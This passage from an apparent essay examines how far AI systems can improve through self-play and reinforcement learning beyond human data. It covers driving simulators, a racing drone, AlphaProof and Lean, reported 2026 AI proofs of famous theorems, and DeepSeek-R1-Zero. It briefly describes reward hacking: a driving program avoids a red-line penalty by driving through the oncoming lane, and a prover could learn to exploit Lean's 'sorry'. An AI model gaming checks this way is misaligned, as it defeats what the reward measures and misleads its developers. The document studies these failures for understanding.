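Training selects for the highest simulated score, so it favours policies that the simulator overrates as well as policies that are good. Suppose 1,000 policies would do equally well on real roads, and the errors in their simulated scores average zero, with a standard deviation of one point. The policy with the best simulated score will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average. A wider search makes this worse, and with a million such policies the average rises to about 4.9 points.

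A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia ran into such errors when it tried Gigaflow's approach on a map of its own city. According to Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, early versions took sharp bends at impossible speeds because the simulator put no limit on the tyres' grip. The highest speed at which a car can take a flat bend is roughly

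v = √(μgr)

where r is the radius of the bend, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the grip. On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, this is about 42 km/h when μ is 0.7 and 57 km/h when μ is 1.3. Without the limit, a simulated car holds the road at 80 km/h too, and the program has no reason to slow down for safety.

Sisask and colleagues added the limit, gave each vehicle a random μ between 0.7 and 1.3, and hid the value from the program, so it had to learn to drive in a way that worked across the whole range. They also varied how strongly each vehicle responded to steering and acceleration by up to 10%. Without that variation, the program made no meaningful progress in CARLA, another simulator, where vehicles respond differently.

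The proxy reward for obeying traffic lights was also flawed. The program lost points for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so it sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations the team reviewed.

The Tartu programs scored 29 and 30 on CARLA's official routes, where Gigaflow scored 93. This is weak evidence against Gigaflow, because the Tartu networks were a tenth of the size, had far less practice and did not train on CARLA's maps. But it does suggest that Gigaflow's success depended on more than self-play alone. The Gigaflow team had repeatedly retrained its program, watched videos of the accidents and fixed bugs in the simulator. By the end, most of the remaining cases of cars "leaving the road" came from tiny gaps in the map files, some less than a millimetre wide.

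### From simulation to a real drone

Drone racing shows that a small amount of real measurement can correct a good simulator. Pilots fly drones through gates at more than 100 km/h, using video from an onboard camera. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) built a drone called Swift that raced three human champions on a real track. It won 15 of 25 races, including most of its races against each pilot, and set the fastest time by half a second.

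Swift learned to fly by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for approaching the next gate and keeping it in view. It did not practise against other drones, so this was reinforcement learning without self-play. The first stage took 50 minutes on one computer. The team then made the simulator more realistic:

1. The policy from the simulator flew the real drone for about 50 seconds, while external cameras measured its exact position.
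2. The team compared these measurements with the drone's own estimates of its position and with the movements that the simulator predicted.
3. It added the differences to the simulator. To correct the predicted acceleration, for example, it averaged the errors from the five most similar moments in the recorded flights.
4. Swift then trained for a fifth as many steps again in the corrected simulator.

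The corrections mattered a lot. In further simulated tests with realistic air resistance or sensor errors, three other methods failed to complete a single lap, while Swift succeeded in every setting. One of the three had trained with random variations in the simulator, like those used in Tartu, so variation alone was not enough in this case. A second round of real measurements made almost no difference to Swift.

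Swift relied on more real data than those 50 seconds. The original simulator's model of air resistance already came from flights on the same track, and Swift also needed a network that could recognise gates in camera images. But none of the flying skill came from recordings of human pilots. Physical measurements were enough because the drone, the track and the task stayed the same. Swift did not take its opponent into account, could not recover from a crash and might have failed if the lighting had changed.

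### Half an hour of human driving

A developer can measure a tyre's grip without knowing anything about other drivers, but their habits are harder to derive from physics. The Tartu team tested this by simulating 63 meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases even though it had priority. When the team hid the line from the program, its behaviour changed in only one case. Copies of the program could evidently avoid each other without the rule that human drivers rely on.

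Developers can add more reward terms for such rules or use some human data. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used human data with a much simpler reward than Gigaflow's, giving +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They trained a small network to imitate recorded drivers, then penalised the self-play program for differing from that network, much as piKL kept Diplomacy programs close to human play. They tested the program among replays of recorded traffic.

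| Training method | Human driving to imitate | Collisions where the program was at fault | Drives that left the road | Drives completed without an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with imitation | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with imitation | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation with further tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

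Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play training cut the program's at-fault collisions by two thirds. But the program also left the road more often, and its overall success rate hardly changed. The 30 minutes were not the only human data used, because recordings supplied the starting positions and destinations for all the self-play training. In the tests, the people around the program were replayed from recordings and could not react to it, so results might differ among real drivers. Still, the comparison shows that a little human data can change how a program treats other road users, even when almost all of its experience, here about 63 years of driving, comes from self-play.

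Other researchers disagree about whether such data is necessary. *SPACeR* (2025) calls the difference between self-play and human driving one of the main obstacles to using these programs on roads, and rewards a program for driving the way a large model of human drivers would. *SHRED* (2026) uses no recorded driving and tries to improve the simulator instead. Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists moved by the same formula as its cars, while *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own rewards, destinations and way of moving.

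### Why experience on the road comes slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to transform most fields over decades, use self-driving cars as a warning against generalising from AlphaZero. According to Transformer's summary of their argument, self-driving developed through a similar loop of practice and improvement, but took decades instead of hours because safety and practical constraints slowed the gathering of new experience in each round. A car company has to make its program fairly safe before it can gather much experience on public roads, then improve it before expanding to harder conditions, whereas a Go program can lose a million games without hurting anyone. Prospect's account of their work also emphasises the many unusual situations that cars encounter. In his slides, Narayanan concludes more generally that adoption limits the speed of innovation,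 because AI now has to "learn by doing".

A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would take nine and a half years to accumulate the experience that Gigaflow produced in under ten days. If simulated experience can replace most of that driving, the time real driving takes matters much less. The history of self-driving doesn't settle whether it can. Cornelisse and colleagues describe imitation of human drivers as the dominant approach, and training at Gigaflow's scale is recent, so the slow progress of earlier systems is only weak evidence about how fast a program trained mainly by self-play could improve.

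Some optimists in Transformer's article also doubt that AI will always need so much experience. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which shows that a better learning method could need far less experience than today's systems do. But the teenager has already spent years learning how objects move and how people behave, so most of the relevant experience came before those 20 hours.

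Companies now use simulation and road data together. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has released recordings of real traffic for research, and the Waymax simulator can turn them into scenes where a program can try something the original driver didn't do. The recordings show which situations occur and how people behave in them, and simulation lets a program attempt each one many times. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving lorries, says it uses self-play to practise dangerous situations that are rare on real roads, and that its program learns on its own to let other vehicles merge. PlusAI is describing its own product, so this is weak evidence of how well the method works in traffic.

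Even a program that learned entirely in simulation would need testing on roads, because the simulator's errors would affect its test scores as well as its training. The American average is one police-reported crash every 829,000 kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that it crashes less often than that, a program would have to drive about 2.5 million kilometres without a crash. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would take about four months to cover that distance, and a substantial change to the program could mean starting again.

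## AlphaProof: mathematics with an exact proof checker

A driving simulator always differs somewhat from real roads, and a system trained in it tends to exploit the differences. Mathematics has no such gap, because a computer can check exactly whether every step of a proof follows from the axioms and the steps before it. But a mathematician has no opponent of equal strength to practise against, and she has unlimited options for what to write next, whereas a Go player chooses from a finite list of legal moves.

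### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics, together with a program that checks it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that passes an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this check by hand, but it has so many steps that people leave it to software.

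Here is a complete Lean proof that if two statements P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h
  simp [h]
```

The first line states the theorem. The other two are tactics, commands that change what remains to be proved.

| After this line | What Lean has to work with | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| The statement | Nothing | For any P and Q, if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true |
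| `intro P Q h` | Two statements, P and Q, and the assumption h that both are true | Q and P are true |
| `simp [h]` | The same | Nothing |

The tactics build a full record of the argument, and a small core program called the kernel checks it. A faulty tactic may fail to produce a proof, but the kernel will accept an invalid proof only if it is faulty too.

Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for unwritten parts of a proof. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, shows that `sorry` closes any goal. A program rewarded for closing goals would soon learn to write it, so developers have to make sure that it doesn't count as a proof.

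Lean checks that a proof fits its formal statement, but it can't check that the statement matches what the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because the real theorem is about positive numbers, while Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of the false version could pass, but a mistake that makes a statement too weak can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one.

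### From human proofs to self-generated ones

DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) defines a position as the current state of the proof in Lean and a move as a tactic, written as text. The program loses one point for each tactic, so it learns to look for short proofs.

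AlphaProof could not feasibly have started from random play. The tactic `simp [h]` has eight characters, and a program choosing each one at random from 50 possible characters would type it about once in 39 trillion attempts. The network was therefore first pretrained on 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical writing. It went through this text about 50 times, with parts of the input hidden to discourage memorisation.

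The pretraining text contained no Lean code. The network learned Lean by imitating about 300,000 steps from Mathlib, a public library of human-written proofs. Each example paired a position with the tactic a person had used there, and the tactics totaled only about five million tokens.

AlphaProof also needed a large and varied supply of statements to practise on, because proofs have no common starting point like the empty board in Go. People have written plenty of mathematical problems, but very few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate problems into Lean, starting from about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. The model then translated problems that already had a known correct translation, and the team kept the attempts that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to it. This increased the number of training examples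 to about 70,000.

The translator turned about a million problems written by people into some 80 million Lean statements, since it wrote many versions of each. It translated only 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems correctly on the first try. These errors did little harm to training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the attempt just as exactly.

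A program called the matchmaker chose which statement to try next and decided at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it. The matchmaker favoured new statements and ones that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others. This made up for the lack of an equal opponent, since AlphaProof learns little from statements it always or never solves. The network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs. Even at this stage, 10% of its training examples came from Mathlib.

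### Searching for a proof

AlphaProof's search is based on AlphaZero's, but it has no list of legal moves, so the network writes several candidate tactics. Lean tries each one, and the search discards those that fail. The network writes more candidates at positions that the search visits often.

Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need a proof. AlphaProof values such a position by its longest remaining branch. If one part seems to need four more steps and the other nine, the value is −9, and the search prioritizes the nine-step part. This saves effort, because a proof of the easy part is useless if the hard part can't be proved.

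AlphaProof can keep extending a single search tree until it finds a proof or runs out of time, whereas a Go program has to commit to a move before its opponent replies. AlphaProof is also safe from the kind of attack that defeats KataGo. An adversary could easily find problems that AlphaProof can't solve, but AlphaProof would then give no answer rather than a wrong one.

Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the roughly 80,000 for the main training. The training greatly improved the network. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each, a rate that earlier versions could not match even with far more search.

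### Practising for a single problem

If a long search failed, AlphaProof could train on the problem itself. Guided by 791 examples, Gemini wrote variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. The most promising variants served as starting points for more, until there were hundreds of thousands of statements for each problem. A copy of AlphaProof then trained on all of them with the same loop as before.

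Suppose the problem is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. Two useful variants would be that it is divisible by 2 and that it is divisible by 3, which together imply the result. Another variant might be that it is divisible by 12, which is false because n = 2 gives 6, but disproving it is also practice.

Hubert and colleagues tested the program on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, and 189 from the Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. The Olympiad set excluded geometry because Mathlib lacked many of the necessary definitions.

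| Method | Average computing time per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

In the last row, AlphaProof used 360,000 times as much computing as in the first and solved less than twice as many Olympiad problems. Results also varied by subject. With training on variants, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the Olympiad problems in number theory and algebra, but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

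At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It trained for two to three days on variants of each problem it solved, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. Another DeepMind program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two programs scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

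Experts translated the problems into Lean for the competition. For each problem that required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested 500 candidates. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% of those to another, but only 7% of those to the hardest.

Other systems have since outperformed AlphaProof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, which also combines a trained network with tree search in Lean, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. Two more systems each solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam.

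### What AlphaProof took from people

| Part of the system | Human data |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical writing |
| First lessons in Lean | About 300,000 steps from human proofs |
| Practice problems | About a million problems in ordinary language, and 3,500 translated by hand |
| Translator and variant writer | Gemini, which had itself trained on human text, with a few thousand expert examples |

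During its main training, AlphaProof learned mostly from its own proofs, but nearly all the problems were versions of ones that people had written. People also built Lean and Mathlib, and Mathlib's definitions reflect several centuries of decisions about which ideas are useful. AlphaProof is therefore much closer to AlphaStar, which imitated human players before it practised, than to AlphaZero.

### AlphaGeometry's synthetic theorems

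DeepMind introduced the first AlphaGeometry in January 2024 and trained it without human proofs or practice problems. The system generated random diagrams of points, lines and circles, then used a program with built-in rules of geometry to work out everything that followed from each one. For each fact, it traced back which parts of the diagram the proof needed. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs.

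The most useful of these theorems had proofs that needed a point or line the theorem didn't mention. For example, a random diagram might contain a triangle ABC with AB = AC, and a point D halfway between B and C. The program can prove that the angles at B and C are equal by comparing triangles ABD and ACD. The conclusion is about ABC alone, so D is an example of a helpful addition. About nine million of the theorems had proofs like this, and a small language model trained on them learned to suggest what to add when the rules alone couldn't complete a proof.

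AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems. The best earlier program had solved ten, and the average gold medallist solved about 26. Google DeepMind (2024) describes the program that competed in 2024 as an improved version of AlphaGeometry.

This is good evidence that a system can learn to prove difficult theorems without human demonstrations. People still supplied the rules of deduction and the types of construction, as they supplied the rules of chess to AlphaZero. The method also suits geometry unusually well, because a program can list everything its rules imply about a small diagram, and a random diagram often contains something interesting. In most of mathematics, random assumptions lead mainly to uninteresting facts.

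### The proofs of 2026

By late 2026, general language models were proving famous theorems that had defeated people for decades. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, defined for large enough s by

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extended from there to nearly all complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis states that every s at which the function is zero has a real part of exactly ½. The positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out.

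Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had found with the company's model Claude. He had prepared for the problem since he was a student. He steered Claude towards an analogy with a related theorem that people had already proved, and Claude then worked out much of the argument in areas where he was not an expert. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that this took months of repeated, expert-guided work. One number theorist said the argument drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so human mathematics was essential to it.

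Alpöge published no ordinary paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day, after four checks:

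1. The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers. Two of these come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

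The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture needed less human guidance, as far as the published accounts show. It states that if a polynomial in n variables, each 0 or 1, has values that stay between 0 and 1 and vary by a reasonable amount, then at least one variable has a substantial influence on the result. The minimum influence depends on the polynomial's degree but not on n. As a consequence, quantum computers have no exponential advantage on most random inputs when they answer yes-or-no questions.

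*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI), reports that PSI's own research system found the proof by running copies of a non-public Anthropic model. PSI also published a complete version of the proof in Lean. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, recalled in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he had written about an earlier attempted proof that turned out to be wrong, the kind of mistake a formal check guards against.

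On 24 November, OpenAI settled how fast a computer can multiply two large matrices, which are square grids of numbers. For matrices with n rows, the work required by the fastest possible method grows roughly as n to the power ω. The ordinary method has an exponent of 3, so doubling n means eight times the work. Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that a lower exponent is possible. OpenAI had proved in October that ω is at most 9/4, and the new proof shows that it is also at least 9/4, so doubling n means about 4.8 times the work at best. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the answer was 2. The result illustrates why AlphaProof practised disproving statements as well as proving them, since even confident experts can be wrong.

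Different systems sometimes reached the same result. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on the same day of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs gave slightly different bounds.

### Finding proofs without Lean

AlphaProof did all its reasoning in Lean, but the newer systems don't need to. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results, and Torres notes that most came from a single prompt. Xena counts 722 papers, of which only about 45% came with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. The models evidently find many proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and they also learn much of their reasoning in it by trial and error. Lean's main role is then to certify the result.

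This role is valuable. Three of the papers without Lean code had to be withdrawn because of a sign error. Other proofs are so hard to read that people would struggle to judge them. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years. She found OpenAI's paper proving it impossible to read without AI help, but the proof has a Lean certificate.

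Checking the statement can still be hard. The AI company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. According to Xena, no one is known to have claimed to have checked them all carefully. It describes the proof itself as the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a seriously garbled version would probably be false.

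### What the proofs imply about human data

No human text contained these proofs, so AI could not have copied them. They are strong evidence that human data does not limit how good AI can become where a computer can check the answer exactly. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argues that sceptics can no longer say AI solves only the open problems that happen to suit it, because people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test. He expects the methods to make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested.

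That prediction goes further than the evidence. Lean can check a step in a fraction of a second, at almost no cost and without side effects. Tests of a new drug or a bridge design can also give a definite answer, but each test is slow and expensive, so a system can't learn from millions of them.

Every one of these systems was built on a language model that had learned from human text, so the proofs don't show that human data was unnecessary either. The Riemann proof also relied on an expert's guidance and on definitions from Mathlib. To show that mathematics needs no human data, a system would have to start from the axioms alone and rediscover much of known mathematics. AlphaGeometry did something like this, but only for one small branch.

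Progress continued without a matching increase in human proofs, which matters more for data exhaustion. AlphaProof learned Lean from five million tokens of human tactics. At 15 tokens a line, the Riemann proof alone would contain about 250 million checked tokens that other models can train on.

### Checking a proof and choosing a problem

An important objection is that Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is worth proving. It would accept a valid proof of 2 = 2 just as it would accept one of the Riemann hypothesis. A system rewarded only for correct proofs could therefore produce millions of true but uninteresting theorems.

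People chose all the famous problems targeted in 2026, and they usually made other choices about the work too. An August 2026 paper on the zeta function names Claude (2026) as its author, but credits a person with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Hubert and colleagues accept that AlphaProof has this limitation. Competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematics keeps adding new ones, and the researchers consider it an open question how to give an AI mathematical taste.

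Taste still matters in formal mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are impressed by AI's ability to prove theorems but deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think a rushed effort would at best waste resources and would probably do lasting damage, even though Lean would have checked every line.

One reply is that a system can partly measure whether a statement is worth proving. A lemma is useful if it makes a hard theorem easier to prove, and AlphaProof's variants are useful if training on them leads to a solution. New ideas can also appear on the way to a fixed goal. According to Moshkovitz, the Unique Games proof invents a completely new kind of code. But such measurements only capture a statement's value for a goal that somebody has already chosen. They can't show that the goal was a good one,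 which is also a difficulty for AI that does AI research.

The objection is much weaker as an argument about running out of data, because a problem takes far less text to state than to solve. If AlphaProof's million human problems averaged 100 tokens each, they would total 100 million tokens, about one three-millionth of the estimated stock of public text. Mathematicians also have many more open questions than time to work on them, so AI systems could make a lot of progress before they needed to choose their own questions.

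## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning after training on human text

AlphaProof imitated human proofs before it practised on its own. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that skipped the imitation step. It went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and learned to solve hard mathematics problems without imitating solutions prepared to teach it. Its name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but it had already been pretrained on trillions of words.

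### What "Zero" leaves out

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on examples of questions with good answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped this stage because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The "Zero" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero refers only to this omission.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. This text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and so many examples of people reasoning. People also wrote most of the practice questions. DeepSeek collected about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, each with a known answer or a set of tests. The mathematics questions averaged 122 tokens each and totalled about three million, roughly a five-millionth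 of the pretraining text.

### Scoring answers against each other

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, with its reasoning first and its final answer at the end.
2. A program scores each answer by rule. It compares a mathematical result with the known one, or runs code against tests. Answers also earn credit for following the required format.
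3. The program compares each score with the average for the group.
4. Training makes the answers that beat the average more probable and the others less probable.

The size of the adjustment depends on the advantage, A. For an answer with score r,

A = (r − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and four of the 16 answers give the correct result, 408. If all 16 follow the format, only correctness matters, so four answers score 1 and twelve score 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

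| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare right answer is strongly reinforced, but the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. This can make most questions useless for training. In *LONGZERO*, Wan and Chen (2026) tested two models on questions the models had written themselves, and only 18% of one model's questions and 13% of the other's received both right and wrong answers.

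Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so reinforcing a correct answer that includes a pointless detour also makes the detour more probable. This matters less over the whole of R1-Zero's training run, which produced about 5.3 million answers, because useful steps appear in correct answers more often than useless steps do. DeepSeek also limited how far each update could change the model and added a small penalty for moving away from a recent copy of it.

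Unlike AlphaZero, R1-Zero has no tree search and no network that estimates the value of a position. Guo and colleagues tried a search modelled on AlphaZero's but could not use it to keep improving the model. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and they found it hard to train a network to judge a half-finished answer.

### Better scores and longer reasoning

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students in which every answer is a whole number. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average for human competitors. It reached 86.7% when the team took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. On the hardest problems in another collection, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

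The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent, as the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The rules didn't reward any of this directly, but longer reasoning led to more correct answers. Both length and accuracy also jumped when the engineers doubled the maximum answer length about four fifths of the way through training.

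Some of the web pages in DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero might have learned its reasoning habits from those answers. To avoid this, the team repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a smaller model released before the first model trained to reason at length. After the same training, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally tuned version. Exposure to other reasoning models therefore probably doesn't fully explain R1-Zero's reasoning.

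R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, since most of the score depended on the final result. It was also poor at writing and general conversation. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, with more human help. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural style, and another model followed their versions to rewrite more. After training on a few thousand of these rewritten examples, an early version of R1 scored only 59.0% on the AIME. Further reinforcement learning and about 800,000 more examples, most of them reasoning that the model had generated, brought the finished R1 to 79.8%.

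### Why random text would not have worked

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the shortest text that earns a point for correctness is one particular sequence of five tokens. A model that chose tokens at random would write that sequence with probability

(1/100,000)⁵ = 10⁻²⁵

Even if the sequence could appear anywhere in an answer of 32,768 tokens, 5.3 million answers would contain it about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ times on average. A success would also teach the model very little, because the text around the answer would be gibberish.

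Pretraining greatly improves these odds. If each attempt has a 15.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct is 1 − 0.844¹⁶, or 93%.

| Chance of success on each attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 15.6% | 93% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 10⁻²⁵ (random text) | About 10⁻²⁴ |

Go has no such problem, because even a game of random moves ends with a winner.

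Starting reinforcement learning from a weak pretrained model can be almost as bad as starting from a random one. Guo and colleagues first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which became repetitive as their answers grew longer and made no meaningful progress on the AIME. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved a great deal. Qwen2-Math-7B also improved despite its size, which suggests that the content of the pretraining text matters too.

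### Whether the training creates new ability

If a model can learn only from answers it already produces occasionally, reinforcement learning may just make those answers more common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

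pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

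Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems, using models of up to 32 billion parameters and as many as 1,024 attempts. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Model | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
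| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The same base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. A version of it that other researchers had trained solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

A model with 1,024 attempts could guess a whole-number answer. The researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes and found that most of these problems had at least one sound solution. Their printed examples are less reassuring. In one, the base model correctly finds that 73 residents of a town own all four listed items, but only because two arithmetic errors of 100 cancel out. Base models also caught up on programming problems, which is stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

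*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) also supports the view that the ability was already in the base model. Its method, which involves no training, repeatedly rewrites parts of a base model's answer, favouring versions to which the model assigns a higher probability. This nearly matched reinforcement learning on the kinds of problem used in that training, and sometimes beat it on others.

### Longer training and the evidence from 2026

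The best-known reply was ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and reported that this expanded the set of problems a model could solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on similar training, found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains in average scores could reflect either new ability or greater reliability.

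Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tried to separate the two by comparing 20 trained models, including a later version of ProRL's, with the models they had started from. Each model had eight attempts at every problem. Yang counted a problem as a sign of new ability if the trained model solved it and the original finished all eight attempts without a correct answer, then subtracted the problems where the reverse happened. The difference was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more often.

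Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, so this test should easily have found new ability if there was much of it. But the rule excludes problems where the original model ran out of space on some attempts. With those problems included, the ProRL model's gain is 6.7 points. All the models in the main comparison had also started with some training in long reasoning, so the results are weaker evidence about a plain base model like the one R1-Zero started from.

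Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that Yue's measure hides new ability. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for this kind of training. If a model solves a problem once in eight practice attempts, its success rate is probably high enough to make a solution within 256 attempts nearly certain. Further practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can stop it from solving other problems.

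Chen and colleagues followed the problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems the model had not yet solved, by making its wrong answers less probable, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose above the base model's level on two difficult tests. A refined version of the method raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, a gain of three problems, and left it almost unchanged on three larger tests. Some of the apparently new solutions may be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

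Other evidence from 2026 is mixed:

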